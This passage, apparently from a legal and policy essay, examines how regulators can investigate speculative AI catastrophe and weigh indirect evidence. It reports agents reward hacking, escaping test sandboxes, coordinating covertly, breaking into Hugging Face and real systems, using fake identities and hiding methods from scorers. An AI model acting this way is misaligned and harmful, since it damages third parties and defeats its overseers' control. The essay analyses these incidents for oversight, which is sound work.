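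**The injury must be to consumers who could not reasonably avoid it.** The potential victims of an escaped agent may never have bought anything from the developer, but the FTC could still have a case. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), another appeals court upheld a judgment against a website that sold people's phone records, even though those people were not its customers. The victims of an AI disaster could hardly have avoided it, since people can't choose whether they share a power grid with an AI company. This is probably the easiest condition for the FTC to meet.

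To decide whether the harm is outweighed by benefits, the FTC must do a cost-benefit analysis, and the 1980 statement includes weaker incentives to innovate among the costs of acting. The FTC has to weigh the benefits of the challenged practice, which may be far narrower than the benefits to customers that a developer would point to. If the practice is running agents without adequate monitoring, the relevant benefit is the money and time the company saved by not monitoring them. The FTC is much more likely to win if the risk of disaster is weighed against those savings than against the benefits of AI as a whole.

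### LabMD and low-probability harm

The dispute over LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, is the closest the courts have come to deciding whether a small chance of a great harm can be "likely". A LabMD employee had installed a music-sharing program, which exposed a document with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. Tiversa, a security company, found the document in 2008 and later gave it to the FTC. The agency charged LabMD with unfair data security in 2013, although it could not name a patient whose identity had been stolen.

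An FTC administrative judge dismissed the case in 2015. He found that the agency had proved only that harm was possible, when the law required it to be probable, and he thought it significant that years had passed without a known victim. The commissioners reversed him in 2016, reasoning that a practice can be unfair even when injury is unlikely, if the potential injury is large enough. They also found that exposing medical records was an injury in itself, whether or not anyone later misused them.

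The commissioners' first argument would matter a great deal for catastrophic risk. Suppose a testing practice carries a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is a substantial $100 million a year, but few people would call the accident likely. The FTC could act against the practice if the size of a potential harm can make up for its low probability, but not if "likely" sets a separate minimum.

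The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that reviewed the case, leaned towards a separate minimum for likelihood. When it suspended the FTC's order in 2016, it doubted that "likely" could reasonably include something with a low likelihood. That ruling was preliminary. In 2018 the court threw out the order because the FTC had told LabMD to make its security reasonable without specifying what it had to do. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's conduct was unfair, so it never decided what "likely" means.

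An FTC lawyer worried about catastrophe would be wise to base the case on a smaller harm. After the incidents of 2026, it would be much easier to show that badly monitored agents were likely to break into someone's computers again than that they were likely to black out a city, and the risk of more break-ins could support the same order to improve monitoring. This approach is less useful against a danger that has no minor version, such as a model's advice on making a pathogen, because the first clear injury could also be the catastrophe.

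### Rytr and harm caused by users

In September 2024, the FTC brought another case over a hypothetical harm, this time against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. The assistant could write detailed customer reviews from very little input, including claims the user had never supplied. The FTC argued that Rytr had given people the means to deceive others and that the feature was unfair because it was likely to fill the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled, and the final order that December barred it from selling a service that generated reviews.

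Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. They objected that the complaint identified no false review that anyone had posted, and that the tool had legitimate uses, such as helping someone write a first draft. Ferguson warned that treating a general-purpose tool as illegal because a customer might commit fraud with it would turn honest inventors into lawbreakers.

Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and the agency adopted his view. On 22 December 2025 he and Mark Meador, by then the only other commissioner, set the order aside, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that they concluded the facts in the original complaint did not amount to a violation and the order burdened innovation without helping consumers. Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's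 consumer-protection bureau, objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner", in a statement quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird.

Other lawyers saw a general change in policy. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) describes the decision as an attempt to rule out cases that rest mainly on speculative misuse. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the agency will require evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness. If so, the FTC will be holding itself to a stricter standard than section 5(n), under which likely harm is enough.

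The Rytr decision weakens some catastrophic-risk cases more than others. Any harm in Rytr's case would have come from customers who chose to post fake reviews. If a model helped a terrorist build a weapon, the harm would be much worse, but the developer would still have supplied a tool with many good uses, and someone else would have committed the crime. An FTC that follows its Rytr reasoning would be reluctant to bring that case before an attack. Loss of control is different because no customer makes the harmful choice, as when a company's own agents break into a stranger's computers during a test.

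The decision also doesn't bind the FTC permanently, since later commissioners could revive the 2024 theory as easily as Ferguson dropped it. It concerns which cases to bring, not which questions to ask. For example, Ferguson opposed liability for speculative misuse but later presided over the demands to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Laws written for catastrophic risk

Newer laws let officials rely less on consumer law when they fear a catastrophe. California's SB 53 does this mostly by requiring companies to report before anyone asks. A large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including unreleased ones. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.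 But the developer writes both the assessments and the summaries, so an official who suspects that either is incomplete has to get the facts from another source.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four categories of incident require someone to have been hurt or a catastrophic risk to have materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes evaluations designed to produce such behaviour. A test agent that quietly breaks into another company's servers might qualify. That could depend on whether it deceived its developer and on what the test was for, and the developer makes the first judgement on both.

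Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, and he can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation without showing any harm. A developer violates the statute if it fails to follow its own published plan, misses a required report, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Violations of a detailed plan are easier to prove than violations of a vague one, which unfortunately gives developers a reason to write vague plans. The law doesn't give the Attorney General a special right to inspect models, so to find out what happened inside a company he relies on his general subpoena power and on employees, whom SB 53 protects from retaliation when they report serious dangers.

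New York's RAISE Act broadly follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. A permanent office could build the technical knowledge that an attorney general's staff would otherwise have to acquire during each investigation.

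European officials have the strongest investigative powers because the EU AI Act lets them examine the model itself. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models through a series of steps in Articles 90 to 93:

- Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its facts and reasons.
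- Under Article 91, the Commission can request a developer's safety documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It doesn't need an alert first.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough, or investigate a systemic risk directly, particularly after an alert. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
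- Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission needs more suspicion to make more intrusive demands. It needs a purpose to request documents, and evidence from an evaluation to ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk. The scientists' alert is especially relevant to speculative risk because experts can use it to prompt an inquiry based on a reasoned suspicion, before any accident, though it doesn't oblige the Commission to act.

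In practice, a "request" under Article 91 resembles an American investigative demand more than a letter from an attorney general, because the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it or supplies misleading information. The fine can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act may not cover agents running on unreleased models, which is where recent incidents would make officials most want to use it. It generally excludes research, testing and development on models before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that such an agent falls outside the Commission's powers. The Commission could reply that the developer's duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life once it is on sale, or that an agent loose on the public internet is no longer part of a laboratory test. Formal proceedings could settle the dispute.

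### What can stop a demand

The most common objection is that a demand is too broad. Jackson accepted that an inquiry could exceed an agency's power if it was too sweeping and too unrelated to its proper subject. One of the salt producers had warned that if the FTC could demand any report it liked, it could make car companies file their cars. Jackson replied that the limits would stop the agency well short of that. In an AI case, a request for every message an agent sent during a known attack would probably be upheld. It would be much harder to defend a request for every message that every agent had ever sent, and investigators might not be able to read the response.

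Courts can block a demand for information that officials issue as punishment, even if it has a good legal basis. In May 2025 the FTC sent one to Media Matters, a left-leaning group that had reported on advertisements appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on Elon Musk's platform X. The agency demanded materials including the group's budgets, its studies of digital advertising, and the data and code needed to repeat them (D.C. Circuit, 2025). Media Matters sued, arguing that the FTC was retaliating against its journalism. In August District Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that the group would probably win and blocked the demand (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*).

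Her ruling was unusual because the FTC had not yet asked any court to enforce the demand. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, calls such an early injunction "almost unheard of". In October, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending the injunction. The dissenting judge thought the evidence of retaliation "sparse", and the FTC warned that the injunction could undermine government investigations more broadly, according to Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*. Media Matters (2026) says the FTC settled in May 2026, withdrew the demand and promised never to issue a similar one. The appeals court had not yet ruled on the injunction itself, so other companies have less precedent to rely on than Media Matters' victory might suggest.

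Media Matters persuaded a judge that the FTC would probably not have issued its demand if it had not wanted to punish the group's speech. An AI developer would struggle to do the same if its AI agents had broken into other people's computers, because the break-ins would obviously explain the agency's questions. The developer's argument would be stronger if officials had singled it out just after its executives criticised the government, and stronger still if they had ignored similar incidents at its competitors. Officials can protect themselves by recording their reasons at the time and asking comparable companies the same questions.

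State subpoenas became easier to challenge in April 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women, for information about its donors. First Choice sued in federal court, and the lower courts dismissed the case because no state court had yet forced the nonprofit to comply. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026). Jenner & Block's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* explains that, in the justices' reasoning, the demand itself could frighten donors away, so First Choice was injured as soon as the demand arrived.

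The Supreme Court decided only that First Choice could sue, and left open whether the subpoena was lawful, according to King & Spalding's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026) overstates the result by reporting that the justices found a likely violation of the First Amendment. Sidley's *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* also stresses that the ruling is narrow, but suggests it could help other subpoena recipients whose donors or political associations a state wants to identify. A subpoena for the names of an AI-safety charity's donors, or for a company's private discussions with its political allies, might raise the same concern, but one for OpenAI's security logs would not.

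The states could also lose their AI laws. An executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order cannot repeal a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. If California lost SB 53, it would lose its regular reports on catastrophic risk, and its officials would know less about which questions to ask. They could still issue subpoenas and sue under the general laws that Bonta used against OpenAI, because those laws apply to every business in the state.

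## Judging the evidence for a disaster that has not happened

Officials can lawfully demand records from an AI developer on little more than suspicion, but they still have to decide whether the suspicion is reasonable. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so all the evidence is indirect: precursor incidents, tests of what models can do, companies' own admissions, warnings from insiders, surveys of experts, and theoretical arguments. By late 2026 this evidence strongly supported the claim that poorly contained AI agents would break into other people's computers, but gave much weaker support to the claim that AI would kill thousands of people or permanently escape human control.

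### How far a piece of evidence should move an official

An alarming incident should make an official more worried only if it was more likely to happen if the danger is serious than if it isn't. The likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as the probability of seeing the evidence if the danger is serious, divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger is not serious.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that a company's research poses a serious danger, and then learns something that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The official's starting odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 5 gives odds of 5 to 99, so the new probability is 5 / (5 + 99), or about 4.8%.

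Counting cases gives the same answer. If 100 of 10,000 companies are dangerous, and the evidence turns up at half of those and a tenth of the rest, it turns up at 50 dangerous companies and 990 safe ones. Of those 1,040 companies, 50 are dangerous, or 4.8%.

If an official puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, evidence that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not should raise that estimate to about 4.8%. The same evidence would make the danger more likely than not only if the official had started above about 17%. Still, a 4.8% chance of a catastrophe is a much better reason to ask questions than a 1% chance.

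A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the figure to about 20%, but only if it were independent of the first. Real incidents often share a cause. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that their models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), both cases involved the same private contractor, Irregular, and resulted from misconfigured environments. An official who treated them as independent evidence about AI would partly be counting the same contractor's mistakes twice.

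Nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of a real incident precisely, and the five in the example is invented. The ratio is useful mainly because it makes an official ask whether the same evidence would have appeared even if the danger were not real. The answer depends on the danger in question, since a break-in by AI agents is much stronger evidence of further break-ins than of human extinction.

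| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor incidents | That a kind of failure can happen | How often it happens, or whether it would grow into a disaster | People count only the incidents that someone noticed and reported |
| Capability tests | What a model can do under set conditions | What it will do in ordinary use | Testers switch off safeguards, and models sometimes cheat |
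| Company admissions | What a company knew or feared | Whether the fear is justified | Companies have legal and commercial reasons to issue warnings |
| Insiders' warnings | That people with private information are worried | Whether most of their colleagues agree | Contented employees rarely speak out |
| Expert surveys | How widely informed opinion varies | The true probability | Results depend on the wording and on who replies |
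| Theoretical arguments | Why a danger might arise and what to look for | Whether real systems fit the assumptions | A flexible theory can explain any behaviour afterwards |

### What the Hugging Face attack established

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented precursor incident. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. But some tasks were impossible because of errors in the test, and agents that received them began looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Some then got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for information about the test.

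Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI-safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents coordinated and others did specialised jobs. Agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway.

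The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They believed it would inspect their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed with answers they had worked out days earlier.

A single case is enough to show that a threat is possible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Before July, an official could reasonably have dismissed such an attack as hypothetical.

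It is much harder to work out how often agents would behave this way. More than half of the agents that used the message board joined the attack, and at its height over 90% of those then on the board were taking part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few percent of the total. A prosecutor would probably quote the larger figures and a defence lawyer the smaller one. Because the agents recruited one another, 700 of them joining one attack is closer to one incident than to 700, and none of these figures measures the chance that a single agent will misbehave.

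OpenAI describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents to occur together. Some evidence supports this. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also built a test of how readily a model would compromise computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. If that result holds in practice, people who use ChatGPT face far less risk than the attack might suggest.

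But some of OpenAI's other findings weaken its argument. Agents had already used the software store in May to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's review of its training records found that the main model behind the attack had increasingly learned to probe its surroundings, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. OpenAI also says that training runs are so large that it is hard to keep out every broken task. Several of its researchers told the outside investigators that models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The combination of conditions behind the attack may have been unusual, but each condition had been present for months.

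The main model was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring about internal testing, because OpenAI was running the agents without ChatGPT's protections when they attacked.

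OpenAI had chances to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The staff made repairs and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. The break-in began four days later, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

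These mistakes are evidence more about OpenAI's management than about AI. An official should care about both, because people lose control of a system only if it misbehaves and its operators fail to stop it. An official could also ask precise questions about the mistakes, such as who decided on 27 June that the run could continue and what that person knew about earlier incidents.

The attack wound down early on 12 July, when many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably shut them off. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that cutting off the agents was enough to halt most of their work. But OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the attack, so the shutdown was probably luck. Agents also broke further into OpenAI's own systems over the following week.

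The outside investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions that matter most for catastrophic risk: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators acknowledge that they can't rule out that it misled them.

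OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although the investigators write that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting decisions. The admission is unusually frank, but it means that the best independent account of the attack depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

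### What capability tests can and can't measure

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, testing seven models on two simulated networks. To measure the most that the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

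Models misbehaved in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate varied widely by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models had no cases in their 44 combined runs. These percentages are unreliable because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

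Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation, according to Help Net Security. That is about one run in 47,000. AISI's rate was nearly 4,000 times as high, even though Mythos 5 was involved in both sets of incidents. The main reason is probably that AISI gave its agents internet access, while most of Anthropic's tests presumably ran without it. AISI also counted a wider range of actions. An official who obtains an incident rate from a company learns little from it without knowing the test conditions and what the company counted.

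AISI has not been able to establish whether the agents knew their targets were real. In Anthropic's three incidents, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 worked out that it was on the live internet but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real, though Anthropic thought even it had gone too far. Clearer instructions and better isolation should prevent much of the harm that comes from confusion, but they would do less to stop a model that knows its target is real and attacks anyway, which is much closer to what people fear from a loss of control.

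OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for its GPT-6 Astra model describes only what the model can do. OpenAI's safety framework reserves this level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The rating is good evidence that Astra could do great damage if it escaped or if a criminal gained full access to it, but it isn't evidence of how likely either event is. OpenAI also set the threshold and judged whether its own model had crossed it. It had some reason not to exaggerate, since such a rating makes restrictions on a valuable product more likely. An investigator would still learn more from the underlying test results than from the rating.

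Cheating can make those results misleading. The agents in ExploitGym had found a way to produce a valid answer to any task without carrying out the required attack. If they had submitted those answers, OpenAI might have recorded a perfect score for a skill they hadn't demonstrated. It would also have missed their ability to work together to get around the rules.

The best reassuring evidence comes from biology. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly gave 153 novices access to either AI models or only the ordinary internet, then asked them to carry out laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the main sequence, so the researchers found no significant benefit from AI. Models do very well on written biology tests, but the trial suggests that such knowledge doesn't easily turn a beginner into a competent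 laboratory worker.

The trial is weak evidence of safety. Those percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026, and a trained biologist might benefit more than a novice. Suppose, for illustration, that such a trial would find no significant benefit 95% of the time if AI gave no help, and 70% of the time if it gave dangerous help. The likelihood ratio would be 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74, so an official who started with a 1% probability that AI gives dangerous help should lower it to about 0.7%. A null result from a small trial is therefore only slightly reassuring.

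### When companies warn about their own products

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed the documents for its initial public offering. It warned investors that any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the losses from a catastrophic incident involving its models, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. It also warned that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

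Anthropic might have written much of the risk section of its IPO filing even if its executives thought a catastrophe very unlikely. A company that sells shares in the United States must disclose the risks to investors, who may sue if it leaves out one that later materialises. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to include remote possibilities. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Anthropic's list took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. The difference may reflect greater danger or just more cautious lawyers.

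The insurance warning is more specific, but it mostly concerns the size of a possible loss. Insurers can refuse to cover something because it is likely to happen, because the loss would bankrupt them, or because they don't know how to price it. Anthropic describes the market for AI insurance as new and still developing, which fits the last explanation well. An official should still note that there may be no one able to compensate the victims, whatever the probability of a disaster.

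Some people suspect that companies advertise danger because it makes their products sound powerful. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents of summer 2026 were a publicity stunt. That explanation fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, and the attack brought OpenAI a subpoena and a lawsuit. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* points out that a government institute is harder to accuse of exaggerating the danger than a company is.

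Some people think AI companies understate the danger of their technology. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. An investor could read the filing's statements about this risk as advertising, legal caution or an understatement of what executives privately believe, and there is no way to tell from the wording alone which reading is right.

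An admission that damages the company making it is more credible than a general warning that AI might be dangerous, which any AI executive can give without admitting to a mistake. OpenAI gained little by disclosing that staff had let a suspicious test continue, and the disclosure helped the lawyers who were preparing to sue it.

Investigators can also compare a company's public warnings with what its employees wrote to one another before they expected outsiders to read it. If executives privately treated catastrophe as a serious possibility and planned for it, their warnings were probably sincere. If they privately dismissed the idea, the warnings are weak evidence of danger and may have misled investors. The most worrying discovery would be that they were more frightened in private than in public. Officials would probably need a subpoena to get these messages, because companies are unlikely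 to volunteer them.

### Insiders, surveys and theory

Employees know about unreleased models and unpublished failures, so their warnings can contain information that outsiders lack. But alarmed employees are much more likely to speak publicly than contented ones. A company with thousands of staff will probably have a dozen who fear disaster, even if most of their colleagues think the risk is tiny. Someone who gives up valuable shares to speak is probably sincere but may still be wrong. An official can learn most from an insider who reports something checkable, such as an ignored alert or a test result that managers suppressed.

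In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within twelve months. As head of Anthropic, he has seen evidence that most people haven't, but he also has a commercial interest in how governments respond. The deadline is useful because anyone will be able to see by September 2027 whether such a swarm has appeared. But he said only that this "could" happen, so he would not be proved wrong if it didn't. Officials can ask him now which test results led him to choose that deadline.

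Surveys reduce the bias that comes from hearing only people who choose to speak up, because researchers choose whom to ask. They can show that concern extends beyond a few campaigners, or that experts disagree widely, but the results are still opinions rather than measured frequencies. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. People who are good at building AI may not be good at forecasting its effects, and nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. Respondents have also read many of the same papers, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently.

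The argument that people could lose control of AI is older than the systems that now worry officials. Theorists such as Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that a capable system would tend to acquire resources and resist interference whatever its final goal, because both help with almost any goal. Deceiving people who might intervene can be useful for the same reason. AISI writes that in 2026 its agent deceived people as a by-product of pursuing its task, and that such deception had been largely theoretical until recently. The theory deserves some credit for predicting this behavior, since a successful prediction is better evidence than an explanation invented afterwards.

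However, a more modest theory also explains most of what happened. AI researchers have long known about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn a reward without doing the task properly. During training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded its models for cheating, so it isn't surprising that they cheated in a test. The agents tried to hide their methods from an automated scorer, but the company found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. To distinguish the two theories, an investigator would look for behaviour that reward hacking explains poorly, such as resisting shutdown after a task has ended.

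Theory is most useful when it tells officials what to look for. It becomes much less useful if its supporters treat bad behaviour by AI agents as confirmation and good behaviour as proof that the agents are hiding something, because then nothing the agents did could count for or against the theory.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that scientific understanding should guide governments, which should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal policy". They also called for research into marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. The trial with 153 novices measured this risk by comparing AI with the ordinary internet.

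The case for a high standard of evidence is strongest when a rule is expensive and hard to reverse. Governor Gavin Newsom used similar reasoning when he vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier AI bill, in 2024. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this standard would be fair only if the available evidence were fair. They think the evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also find it easier to study harms they can measure in a laboratory than effects on a whole society, and many of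 these researchers are employed or funded by technology companies.

Unprecedented harms are a particular problem because the record looks good until the first disaster. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped engineers to discount safety warnings before it exploded in 1986. They also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In their view, a government that waits for strong evidence before requiring transparency may never get it, since companies hold the evidence. They therefore want governments to make learning about AI's risks their first aim, and they propose 15 policy goals for doing so.

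They add that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors, including a vice-president for AI research at Meta, had industry ties that it did not disclose. This is a fair complaint and a reason to read the article more carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Casper and colleagues are persuasive about what companies keep private, but less so if they mean that the evidence as a whole understates the danger. Testers deliberately switch off safeguards, journalists prefer stories about rogue agents to stories about uneventful tests, and researchers who worry about AI often choose to study its worst behaviour. These practices all push the evidence towards overstating the danger. A lack of evidence is also not enough reason to investigate, because officials lack evidence about almost everything. They need some reason to think that a particular company has records that would make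 them more or less worried. OpenAI clearly had such records after July 2026, while a small firm that had never run an autonomous agent probably would not.

The Hugging Face attack provides evidence for both sides. OpenAI published far more about it than Microsoft had about Bing, which shows that companies don't always hide their failures. But OpenAI also agreed on the limits of the outside investigation, which did not cover whether there was worse behaviour or a broader pattern.

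The two sides agree on a good deal if the proposed action is only an investigation. A subpoena commits the government to very little, since officials can drop the matter if the records are reassuring. Bommasani and his co-authors reserved their high standard for policies that commit the government to a great deal, and they also support incident reporting and monitoring. Casado objects to departing from existing regulation, but the FTC and California relied on existing laws. Casper and colleagues want governments to gather evidence in any case. All of them could consistently support a demand for the records of a known attack.

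In August 2026, state attorneys general asked OpenAI to halt the kind of testing that led to the breach. Bommasani would probably disagree with Casper and colleagues about this request, which would have been a committal policy if the states could have enforced it. Bommasani's standard would require strong evidence that further testing would cause serious harm, while Casper and colleagues could answer that OpenAI held most of that evidence. Officials could avoid much of this disagreement by demanding the records first and deciding about a halt after reading them, unless they think the danger is so close that the records would arrive too late.

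## Estimating the probability of an unprecedented event

No method gives a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe. Officials can ask experts, extrapolate from smaller incidents, or commission scenarios for underwriters to price, but each relies partly on a guess that nobody can check. The results are still good enough to test some strong claims, such as a developer's claim that a danger is negligible.

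An official's final estimate depends heavily on the starting one. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5, an official who started at 1% moves to about 4.8%, while a colleague who started at one in a million moves to only five in a million. Their estimates still differ by a factor of nearly 10,000, even though both have read the same records.

### Asking experts

To get a probability from experts, researchers define an event and a deadline, recruit a panel, ask each member for an estimate, and report the median and spread. The answers depend heavily on how the event is defined. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026, the median AI expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Among superforecasters, people with unusually good records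 of predicting other events, the median was 70%.

The institute also asked about a disaster in which AI directly kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the probability of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The best-known figures for extinction come from a tournament the institute ran in 2022 and a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) discuss the tournament in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and AI Impacts defends the survey in its *FAQ*.

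| Survey | Event | Respondents | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | AI experts | 62% |
| Same | Same | Superforecasters | 70% |
| Same | Same | General public | 35% |
| Same | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100, slow progress | AI experts | 2% |
| Same | Same, rapid progress | AI experts | 10% |
| 2022 tournament, in Narayanan and Kapoor | Extinction from AI, by 2100 | AI experts | 3% |
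| Same | Same | Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or something similar | AI researchers | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |

In 2022, superforecasters were much less worried than AI experts about extinction, but in 2026 they were slightly more worried about a smaller disaster. Much of the disagreement among informed people therefore seems to be about how bad an AI disaster could get, and few doubt that a bad one is possible.

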